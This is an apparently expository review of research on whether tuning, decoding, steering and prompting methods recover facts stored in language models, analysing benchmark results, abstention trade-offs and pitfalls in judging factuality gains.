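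Combining the models produced larger gains than DoLa, which raised the tuned 13B model from 75.9% to 77.3% on TriviaQA. But the combination did not produce similar gains on longer text. On biographies by Llama 2 7B, it scored 63.9 for factual precision, compared with 63.8 for greedy decoding from the tuned model. When the method paired the 7B chat model with the larger 70B base model, TriviaQA accuracy reached 80.4%, though the extra facts came from outside the smaller model.

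### How much recall does tuning cost?

The base models' example questions may explain part of their advantage over the tuned ones. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) therefore gave base and tuned versions of the same model the same unfinished sentences, such as "The area of X is". They sampled 8 to 12 answers per wording for 100 places and counted answers within 5% of the true area as correct. The accuracy columns use each model's most common answer, and the last two columns give the share of places with at least one correct answer among the samples.

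| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base, any sample | Tuned, any sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 90% | 87% |

The drop in score after tuning varies greatly between tuning runs. On the full task, which also covers borders, awards and other facts, replacing the base model's weights with the tuned ones lowered the score by 8.5 points for both Gemma 3 models, by 1.6 for Mistral Nemo and not at all for Gemma 2. A method that restores facts from the base model therefore has little to restore in Mistral Nemo and Gemma 2.

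Khalil and Mourad's experiment shows that the correct answers became rare after Gemma 3 27B was tuned. They conclude that the tuned model lost facts, but the experiment does not establish this. Tuned models tend to give less varied answers, which would lower the chance of seeing a correct one even if the facts were still stored. A separate storage test on the tuned model would be needed to tell whether they were.

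### How tuning on poorly stored facts harms recall

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) shows how tuning can hide a fact without erasing it. The paper analyses a one-layer model that divides its attention between the subject of a question, such as an athlete's name, and the words that identify the type of question, such as "which sport". Attention to the name favours the athlete's own sport, while attention to the question words favours a generic guess, such as soccer.

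Suppose the name gives tennis a score of 3 and the question words give soccer a score of 2. With attention divided equally, tennis wins by 1.5 to 1. If attention to the name falls to 30%, soccer wins by 1.4 to 0.9. If the model had stored the fact more strongly, so that the name gave tennis a score of 6, tennis would still win by 1.8 to 1.4. As attention to the name falls, the model therefore gets weakly stored facts wrong before strongly stored ones.

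Tuning shifts attention towards whichever part of the question better predicts the training answer. For a poorly stored fact, that part is often the question words, which appear in every question of the same type. Training on some obscure athletes can therefore make the model ignore other athletes' names too. The associations between names and sports remain in the weights, so the resulting errors are recall failures.

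Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on questions about countries, sports and occupations. All the training questions had the answer USA, soccer or actor, and all the test questions had other answers. Training on well-known subjects gave 44.5% accuracy, while training on obscure ones gave 37.4%. The model trained on obscure subjects also had weaker attention to the subject's name. Both sets of training answers were true, so accurate tuning data isn't enough to protect recall.

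Training a model on new facts can cause a different kind of damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5B Qwen model on 8,000 facts that it answered reliably and 8,000 that it never answered correctly. Its accuracy on other facts it had known reliably before training rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

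Similarity between old and new names seems to be the main reason that learning new facts makes a model less accurate on old ones. Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a country. Learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece could make the model more likely to place Milan there too. With a million such facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. When the invented places had random codes for names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, although the model learned just as many facts. Limited storage space would not explain this difference.

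The two accounts are compatible. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned almost none of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Shifts in attention therefore did little damage in their experiment, but they tested only facts that the model recalled reliably, which Ghosal and colleagues expect to survive such shifts. Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the lost facts may still be stored.

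Proxy-tuning avoids direct interference in the large model because it doesn't change that model's weights, but interference in the small model can still carry over. If tuning pushes the small model's answer for Milan towards Greece, the ratio between the tuned and base small models' probabilities will push the large model's answer the same way. Collaborative decoding is safer in this respect because it takes critical tokens from the base model alone.

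Developers can also prevent much of the damage during tuning. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version, which reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points while the model still learned the new facts. When they tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses, accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak with the penalty, compared with 7.4 points without it.

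Removing unfamiliar facts from the tuning data is another option, but it mostly makes models more cautious. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) questioned a 4B Qwen base model about each factual claim in its tuning data and removed the claims it could not recall consistently. When the tuned model was asked for biographies of 500 people, the share of supported claims rose from 36% to 56%, but refusals rose from 4 to 252 and the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Completed biographies averaged about 10 supported claims in both cases, even though the people the model still wrote about after filtering were probably better known.

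## Can steering a model's activations bring out facts it fails to state?

Logit arithmetic works on scores the network has already computed, whereas steering changes the activations that later layers use to compute them. Steering might therefore bring out stored facts that barely affect the logits. The best-known steering method doubled one tuned model's score on TruthfulQA, but it adds the same vector for every question and usually lowers accuracy when a model has to recall answers freely. Methods that adapt to each question are better suited to recovering facts, but the evidence that they recover them is still weak.

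### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, began with a gap of about 40 points in LLaMA-7B. Probes could tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones far more often than the model gave true answers itself. The gap overstates what the model was failing to say, because a probe that guesses between "true" and "false" is right half the time and a model writing its own answer has no such head start. Their method tries to close the gap in five steps:

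1. Pair each TruthfulQA question with its labelled true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs. Run the model on each pair and record the output of every attention head, a unit that carries information between tokens, at the last token.
2. Train a separate linear probe on each head to predict whether the answer is true. In LLaMA-7B, many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%.
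3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues kept 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024.
4. For each of these heads, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. This gives a direction θ, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
5. While the model writes, replace each chosen head's output h with h + ασθ at every token.

The strength α was 15 for LLaMA-7B, so steering shifted the activations by 15 times their usual spread. As α increases, the model outputs "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness first rises and then falls.

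In the headline result, the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, though Li and colleagues call it truthfulness. Truthfulness alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, which implies that informativeness fell only from about 99% to 98%, so refusals explain little of Alpaca's gain. They explain more of the gain for Vicuna, another tuned model, whose truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6% while its implied informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%.

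The directions were computed without the test questions, so the labelled data did not supply the answers. But the model may not have recalled many more facts. When Alpaca ranked supplied answers, its accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. The intervention seems to have changed the kind of answer Alpaca writes much more than which answers it considers likely. A prompt can have a similar effect. Using 5% of the questions, the intervention raised the base model LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and doing both raised it to 51.4%.

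When Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions to two other datasets, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. In both tests, the model only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than one false answer written by GPT-4. This is much easier than producing the answer unaided, and guessing would score 50%.

Results were worse for free recall. In *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024) tested inference-time intervention on three Llama models and four sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell for every model on every set. On TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B lost less than 1 percentage point, while Llama 3 8B fell from 73.7% to 61.3%.

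They suspect the problem lies in their training data, where the models wrote the false answers and the labels were automatic, so the directions may have partly separated reference answers from model-written ones. But the method was also unreliable when they used TruthfulQA's human-written answers. The combined score on that benchmark rose from 32.9% to 41.7% for Llama 2 13B but fell from 47.7% to 32.3% for Llama 3 8B.

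### Why one direction cannot name the answer

Suppose we add a vector d to the last layer's activations. Ignoring a rescaling step, the new logit of token v is

z′(v) = z(v) + α (u_v · d)

where u_v is the list of output weights for that token. The added term depends on the token but not on the question. A vector that favours Olympia over Seattle would help with the capital of Washington State, but it would push the model towards the same wrong answer when someone asks for the state's largest city.

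Inference-time intervention acts in earlier layers, so the same push can have different effects on different questions. But the push carries no information about the question. Li and colleagues point out that it can be built permanently into the model's bias terms, the numbers the network adds whatever the input. So if a steered model names Olympia, the name must come from activations that the question produced.

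A shared direction could still help by strengthening a signal the model already has. In the earlier example, Seattle has a logit of 1.2 and Olympia 0.9. Suppose that 0.4 of Olympia's logit comes from heads that look up facts about Washington State. If adding the shared direction doubled those heads' output, Olympia's logit would rise to 1.3 and Olympia would become the answer. If the model had never stored the capital, those heads would add nothing to Olympia's logit, so doubling their output would not raise it.

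A shared direction can also raise a truthfulness score by making the model less likely to repeat popular claims or more likely to refuse. Neither change requires the model to retrieve a particular name or date.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Refusal is the best understood of these effects. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied it with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

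Across all four entity types, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. In the 2B model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. Titles of songs released after the models' training data ended also activated the "unknown" features more often.

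Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model and used them to steer the tuned chat model. When they added the "unknown" direction, the 2B chat model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction had a weaker, opposite effect. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but the steered model made up an answer. The added vectors were large, about twice the size of the activations, and the effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

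Steering towards "known" therefore makes the model answer as if it knew about Wilson Brown, without giving it any knowledge of him. The same direction could help with a real player whose details the model has stored, because it also affects how the model looks facts up. Heads that extract an entity's attributes attend more to its name when the entity is known. Adding the "known" direction increased that attention, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced it even for known entities. In the analysis by Ghosal and colleagues, weak attention to the subject's name hid stored facts, so increasing it might recover some. However, Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals and attention, and did not test whether steering produced more correct answers.

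They also found a feature that, in Gemma 2B's chat version, was more active before the wrong answer in about 73% of pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In ordinary text, the feature responded to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". A signal like this could be used to make a model abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but it contains no information about the right answer.

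### Corrections that depend on the question

Some newer methods adjust the steering for each question. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) computes several directions for different kinds of error and sets the strength according to how truthful the current activations look. *TruthFlow* (2025) trains a second network to turn each question's activations into a correction for that question. To remove noise, it keeps only the part of the correction that lies along the main directions seen in training. A question-dependent correction can favour Olympia on one question and Seattle on another. But the second network, like a large probe, could also supply answers it learned from its labelled training data.

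Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang leave the activations unchanged and use them to choose tokens. They call the method CoDec, for confidence-guided decoding:

1. The model writes four answers to each training question, and an automatic check marks them right or wrong.
2. A linear classifier learns to predict from the last layer's activations how likely an answer is to be correct.
3. At each step of a new answer, the method tries the model's seven most probable tokens and reads the activations that each one produces.
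4. It picks the token with the highest value of 0.3 × probability + 0.7 × confidence.
5. It keeps the finished answer only if the classifier is more confident in it than in the ordinary greedy answer.

Suppose Seattle has a probability of .44 and a confidence of .4, while Olympia has .33 and .6. Their scores are .41 and .52, so Olympia is chosen. This works only if the correct token is among the top seven and the classifier identifies it as correct.

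The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for TruthfulQA, where it gives the product of truthfulness and informativeness. SciQ contains science questions, and WikiQA contains search queries with answers in Wikipedia.

| Test | Llama 2 7B: greedy | CoDec | Llama 2 13B: greedy | CoDec | Llama 3 8B: greedy | CoDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 27.5 | 41.1 | 28.6 | 39.9 | 25.0 | 37.8 |
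| TriviaQA | 68.9 | 69.9 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| Natural Questions | 32.8 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 39.6 | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| SciQ | 64.8 | 63.9 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 72.5 |
| WikiQA | 23.1 | 23.1 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 25.9 | 26.3 |

CoDec improves TruthfulQA scores by 11 to 14 points and barely changes scores on the other benchmarks. The largest gain on recall is 2.2 points, for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions. Most of the other differences are too small to distinguish from noise, since even the larger test sets have only 1,000 questions each.

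Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang suggest that during pretraining the models learned the truth about many misconceptions, but not the facts that SciQ asks for. On the question of which subjects Einstein flunked, greedy decoding answered maths and physics, while CoDec answered that there was no evidence he flunked any. On a question about which group of animals has about 6,200 known species, CoDec changed the answer from "mammals" to "birds", which was also wrong.

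The explanation is plausible for individual questions, but the paper did not test whether the models had stored the SciQ facts. It also fits the totals poorly. The models answer about twice as many SciQ questions correctly as Natural Questions, so they seem to lack more of the facts in Natural Questions. Yet CoDec did slightly better on Natural Questions.

The gain on TruthfulQA also doesn't have to come from recalling particular facts. A classifier trained on other misconceptions could learn to prefer denials in general. In some versions, part of the gain comes from the model answering fewer questions. When the classifier was trained on human-written answers, Llama 2 7B's truthfulness rose from 42.4% to 77.2%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 91.4% to 72.6%.

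### Feeding later activations into earlier layers

A model can also fail to use a stored fact because it needs the fact too late in its computation. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. They found that the model usually takes the first step in the early layers and the second in later ones. When the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact needed for the second.

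They tested this on prompts that six models had failed, even though each model could complete both steps separately. Both facts were therefore stored and expressed, and only the combination was missing. The technique, back-patching, has three steps:

1. Run the prompt and save the activations of one token at a late layer.
2. Run the prompt again, and put the saved activations in place of the same token's activations at an earlier layer.
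3. Let the rest of the network continue from there.

This runs the layers in between a second time, on the partly finished result, with no new weights, documents or labelled examples. At least one pair of layers led to the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the token. The share was about 57% for Llama 3 70B.

These percentages measure how often at least one pair of layers worked, not how accurate a usable method would be. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and finding one that worked requires already knowing the answer. Choosing one of 496 pairs can convey up to 9 bits, slightly more than it takes to specify a birthday. If each pair produced a random date, at least one would match the right birthday 74% of the time. Back-patched answers are not random, and random names would match far less often, but more attempts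 still give more chances to match by luck.

The evidence would be much stronger if the researchers chose one pair of layers using some questions, applied it to new ones, and counted both the answers it corrected and the answers it broke. Biran and colleagues report that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but this too means only that at least one pair of layers preserved each answer.

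The pattern of successes supports Biran and colleagues' explanation. Patching the last token in Llama 2 13B worked most often with a late source layer and an early target layer, as we would expect if the second step needed more layers. But they say that back-patching is not yet a practical way to answer questions, and they expect that having the model write out its reasoning would work far better. So the experiment is good evidence that the order of computation can prevent a model from answering, but weaker evidence that an intervention could reliably fix this.

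### When steering fails or costs capability

Later tests have made inference-time intervention look less dependable. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports that the method raised one Qwen model's combined TruthfulQA score only from 67.5% to 67.8%. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares inference-time intervention with a newer method, Activation-LQR, which measures how strongly a feature is present at each layer and steers only as much as needed to reach a target. The table gives TruthfulQA scores and accuracy on MMLU, which the researchers did not use to tune the methods.

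| Model | TruthfulQA: original | Inference-time intervention | Activation-LQR | MMLU: original | Inference-time intervention | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6 | 47.5 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.2 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.3 | 53.2 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 75.4 |

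Inference-time intervention raised TruthfulQA scores for two of these models and slightly lowered them for the other two. Activation-LQR produced large gains on all four, but the two Qwen models lost about 7 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. If the method brought out stored facts in general, MMLU scores should have risen or at least held steady. A third method, Activation Addition, lowered MMLU scores by 17 to 18 points for three of the models.

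Steering can also work on multiple-choice questions but fail when the model writes freely. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, computed directions for hallucination in four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions, steering towards or away from hallucination changed the models' choices as intended in seven of eight cases. On open-ended prompts, a judge model rated hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering away from hallucination did not reduce it. The open-ended test had only 24 prompts, and nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones.

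Raj chose the steering strengths to keep losses on MMLU and two other exams within 3 points. Accuracy on GSM8K still fell by an average of 10 points across the seven behaviours he steered. Each setting was tested on only 64 maths problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings, so the average is more reliable than any single result.

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most negative finding, which is also one of the hardest to interpret. Roy and colleagues computed the difference between a model's activations before right and wrong TriviaQA answers and steered along it. They tried six strengths on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters and corrected no wrong answers. This would be expected if the direction indicates only that an error is likely. But the result stayed at zero under random sampling, when the largest Qwen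 model should have answered a few of its roughly 180 missed questions correctly by chance. The steering or the scoring may therefore have been faulty. Roy and colleagues also changed only one layer at one position, so their experiment provides little evidence about methods that act throughout an answer.

Results from a few models don't reliably predict results for others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families with DoLa and two methods that add vectors representing a task. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

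## How much of the measured gain is recall, and how much is caution or measurement?

A model's factuality score can rise without better recall if the model becomes more cautious or writes in a style that the judge prefers. Sun checked for both effects in a controlled study. On a tuned Llama model, layer contrast, contrastive decoding and steering produced no detectable gain, while asking the model to reason first raised the number of correct answers.

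### The arithmetic of abstention

Suppose we ask a model 100 questions. It knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, and one guess in ten is right. That gives 46 correct answers and 54 wrong ones. We can score the result in several ways:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions.
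- The guess rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

The table compares this model with three altered versions of it.

| What the model does | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Error rate | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 46 | 54 | 0 | 54% | 100% |
| Declines whenever it would have to guess | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0% | 0% |
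| Declines 50 of the 60 guesses and 4 of the 40 known answers | 37 | 9 | 54 | 9% | 14% |
| Recalls 10 more facts and answers everything | 55 | 45 | 0 | 45% | 100% |

Perfect caution removes every error and loses only the six lucky guesses. Imperfect caution is more realistic, because no known signal completely separates knowledge from guesswork. It cuts errors by five sixths but loses nine correct answers. Only the version in the last row states more facts than the original, but it makes five times as many errors as the imperfectly cautious version, and its guess rate is unchanged. Ranking the versions by errors alone would put the one that recovers facts behind two that recover none.

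Accuracy has the opposite weakness. If the perfectly cautious model went back to guessing, its accuracy would rise from 40% to 46% even though it had learned nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, argues that grading without penalizing wrong answers encourages developers to have their models attempt every question. The firm therefore also reports a net score, which is accuracy minus the error rate. Under that rule, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The four versions in the table would score −8, 40, 28 and 10.

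Real models show the same trade-off. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Errors fell by about two thirds, and the share of correct answers went down slightly. The guess rate, which is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not get right, fell from 99% to 33%.

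### Knowledge and willingness to guess in current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. Each model answers 3,000 private questions once, without tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the guess rate defined above, with partly correct answers counted alongside declined ones. "Guess" is a simplification, because the rate also includes misconceptions that a model repeats confidently.

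Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports the October results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly and had a guess rate of 4%, so it gave about two wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly but had a higher guess rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had guess rates of 50%.

A model can also recall many facts and still guess often. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. Fable's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12 of every 100 questions, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a guess rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the list, though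 it presumably recalls far fewer of the answers.

Training can change recall and caution separately. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A combined score can hide such differences. On the benchmark's older question set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra. Per 100 questions, Argon got about 50 right and 8 wrong, while Astra got about 63 right and 19 wrong.

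The choice of questions also affects the guess rate. For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's guess rate was 15% on the old set and 4% on the new one. Correcting faulty questions could explain part of that drop, because a model that gives the right answer when the answer key is wrong is counted as guessing. But faulty questions should have affected other models too, and GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%.

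Developers' own figures can differ far more. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within a day. OpenAI described its changes as fixes. Neither number can be compared with Artificial Analysis's 50%, which comes from a different test and excludes every question the model answered correctly.

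These tests compare models that differ in pretraining and tuning, so they don't measure the effect of any decoding method. The closest comparison is between two effort settings of Gemini 4 Carbon, whose guess rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, which allows more thinking. A setting at answer time may therefore change how readily a model guesses without changing its weights.

### Fifteen methods under six controls

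Sun's *Controlled Study* applied this kind of scrutiny to decoding itself. It covers five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four of them tuned, and three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, a set of questions built to test for hallucination. The 15 methods fall into four groups:

- Simple decoding changes the temperature or uses top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set total.
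- Earlier truthfulness methods include DoLa, contrastive decoding and inference-time intervention.
- Learned adapters are small trained additions to a model whose own weights stay fixed.
- Deliberative prompting has the model reason before answering, or criticise and revise a first answer.

The six controls were training data that did not overlap with the test questions, several judge models, simple baselines, separate checks of length and refusals, confidence intervals, and repeated runs. Sun did not apply all six to every method.

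Most of the results come from one tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that the main judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated both truthful and informative. Greedy scores vary because the methods ran on different questions or in different runs.

| Method | Questions | Greedy | With the method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
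| DoLa, best of 7 settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| Inference-time intervention, best of 4 strengths | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
| TRACE-LD (adapter) | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 |
| HiddenSteer (adapter) | 200 | 56.5 | 52.5 | −4.0 |
| LoRA (adapter) | 100 | 59.0 | 49.0 | −10.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |

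DoLa originally gained 12 to 17 points on base LLaMA models, and inference-time intervention doubled Alpaca's score. In Sun's experiments, both did slightly worse than greedy decoding, even at their best settings. This may be because instruction tuning already achieves most of what changes to the logits can, though Sun did not test this. Greedy decoding scored 61.1%, well above the baselines in the original experiments.

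The contrastive decoding result is the clearest case of caution. Truthfulness rose from 66% to 93%, but informativeness fell from 69% to 61%, and the share of answers that were both fell by 2 points. Truthful but uninformative answers rose from 7 to 36 out of 100. When Sun increased the strength of the contrast from 0.1 to 2, informativeness dropped from 76% to 42%, while truthfulness moved between 84% and 93% with no trend.

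TRACE-LD, which is a different method from Ranade's TRACE, was tested in the most detail. It reads the model's activations and top 50 logits and adjusts each logit by up to 2 in either direction. Sun trained it on 512 pairs from HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, it correctly answered 72 questions that greedy decoding missed, but missed 88 that greedy decoding answered correctly. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time, so the 2-point loss is not statistically significant. On HaluEval, TRACE-LD lost 5.8 points (95% interval from −9.2 to −2.4), even though its training pairs came from the same dataset.

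Its corrections also seem poorly targeted. They changed 15.3% of the tokens, spread evenly through the answers, and more than half of these were function words such as "the" or "of". A method that corrected facts should mostly change names, numbers and other content words.

TriviaQA gives the best measure of recall in the study, because a refusal earns nothing there. Greedy decoding got 75.6% of 500 questions right. A temperature of 0.3 scored 76.2%, self-critique 75.3% and TRACE-LD 74.2%. The chain-of-thought prompt scored 81.2%, or 28 more correct answers than greedy decoding. Even if we treat the two runs as independent samples, a gap of 5.6 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. This comparison did not include DoLa, contrastive decoding or steering, so the study has no direct evidence about plain recall for those methods.

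The benefit of a prompt also depends on the model and the benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chain-of-thought raised the TriviaQA score from 62.8% to 78.8%, but on TruthfulQA it scored 75.5%, slightly below the 76.1% from greedy decoding. With the 70B Llama model, which already answered about 90% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, the gain was only about 2 points. Sun's logs don't include the number of questions used in the Qwen runs.

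### How a gain can come from the experiment

Sun trained an earlier version of the adapter on TruthfulQA pairs that covered 27% of the test questions, and it gained 7.5 points over its own greedy baseline. The version without overlap lost 2 points. The overlap makes the 7.5-point gain untrustworthy, but Sun's data are not enough to show that memorised answers caused it. The two runs also generated their answers differently, and in a separate test of a simpler adapter, the version with 27% overlap scored 1.5 points below greedy decoding, while the version with no overlap scored 1.5 points above.

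A small gain can seem more important than it is when a baseline is missing. On the first 100 TruthfulQA questions, TRACE-LD scored 1 point above greedy decoding. Either lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3 or using top-p sampling at 0.5 gained 2 points without any training.

Refusals and answer length also affect the comparison. In one run of 200 questions, TRACE-LD's answers averaged 55 tokens and greedy decoding's 31, and greedy decoding replied "I have no comment" to 15 questions. TRACE-LD finished one question ahead overall. It gained six on the questions that greedy decoding had refused and lost five on the rest, so its whole advantage came from less cautious answering. Longer answers don't explain the chain-of-thought result, however, because a concise version of that prompt gained 14 points with answers less than half as long as greedy decoding's.

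Changing the judge can reverse a result. Sun had two more models score the same 817 greedy answers and their self-critique revisions.

| Judge | Greedy | Revised | Difference | Difference on the 408 longer revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 | +7.1 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9 | 53.6 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | 35.5 | −3.9 | −7.4 |

On the 382 revisions that were shorter than the original answer, no judge detected a difference, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from the longer ones. The experiment helped make those revisions longer by allowing at most 128 tokens for the first answer and 256 for the revision. As a result, 595 of the first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. Some judges may have rewarded the revisions for being complete. Sun suggests that a strict judge would penalize them instead, because one false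 claim makes an answer untruthful under the scoring rules, and a longer answer has more chances to include one. Without human ratings, we can't tell which judge is right.

The score also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. When Sun gave the judge the same greedy answers with three different prompts, the score ranged from 76% to 83%. That range is larger than most of the differences between decoding methods in the study.

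Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the judges can differ. Early TruthfulQA papers used a tuned version of GPT-3, which OpenAI no longer supports, while Yu and colleagues used tuned Llama 2 7B models. A method's gain over greedy decoding within one paper is safer evidence than its absolute score, although Sun's self-critique result shows that even the gain can depend on the judge.

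Multiple-choice scoring avoids the judge but has its own problems. TruthfulQA's MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the best answer a higher probability than any false one, and its MC2 score is the share of probability that goes to true answers. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026), DoLa raised one model's MC1 from 18% to 54% while its MC2 fell from 74% to 42%. For a second model, MC1 rose from 28% to 88% and MC2 fell from 81% to 17%. The paper attributes the pattern to DoLa focusing on narrow factual cues. But a model that nearly always ranks the best answer first should usually give true answers a sizeable share of the probability, so a problem with the scoring seems at least as likely an explanation for the second result. Either way, a researcher could make DoLa look very good or very bad by reporting only one of the two scores.

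### Why no detected gain is not proof of no effect

Sun's samples are too small to rule out modest benefits. On 100 questions, a 2-point loss is a difference of two answers, and greedy decoding scored 59%, 61% and 58% in three repeated runs. For TRACE-LD, the 95% interval ran from −13 to +5 points on the first 100 questions and from −4.9 to +1.1 on all 817. The full test makes a gain of several points unlikely but does not rule out a gain of 1 point.

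We can estimate how many questions a more precise test would need. TRACE-LD and greedy decoding received different marks on 160 of the 817 questions, or about 20%. With a small average difference, the margin of error is then roughly

1.96 × √(0.196/n)

where n is the number of questions. This gives 3 points for n = 817, in line with Sun's interval. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,900 questions, more than twice as many as TruthfulQA contains. PruneCD's gains on TriviaQA, which were about 1 point or less, would be invisible in a test of this size.

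DoLa, contrastive decoding and steering were each tested on only 100 or 200 questions. If DoLa changes whether an answer is marked correct about as often as TRACE-LD does, the margin of error on 200 questions is about 6 points. DoLa's loss of 1 point would then be hard to reconcile with a true gain of 12 points, but compatible with a true gain of 3 or 4. All seven DoLa settings scored below greedy decoding, but they were tested on the same questions, so the seven results are not independent.

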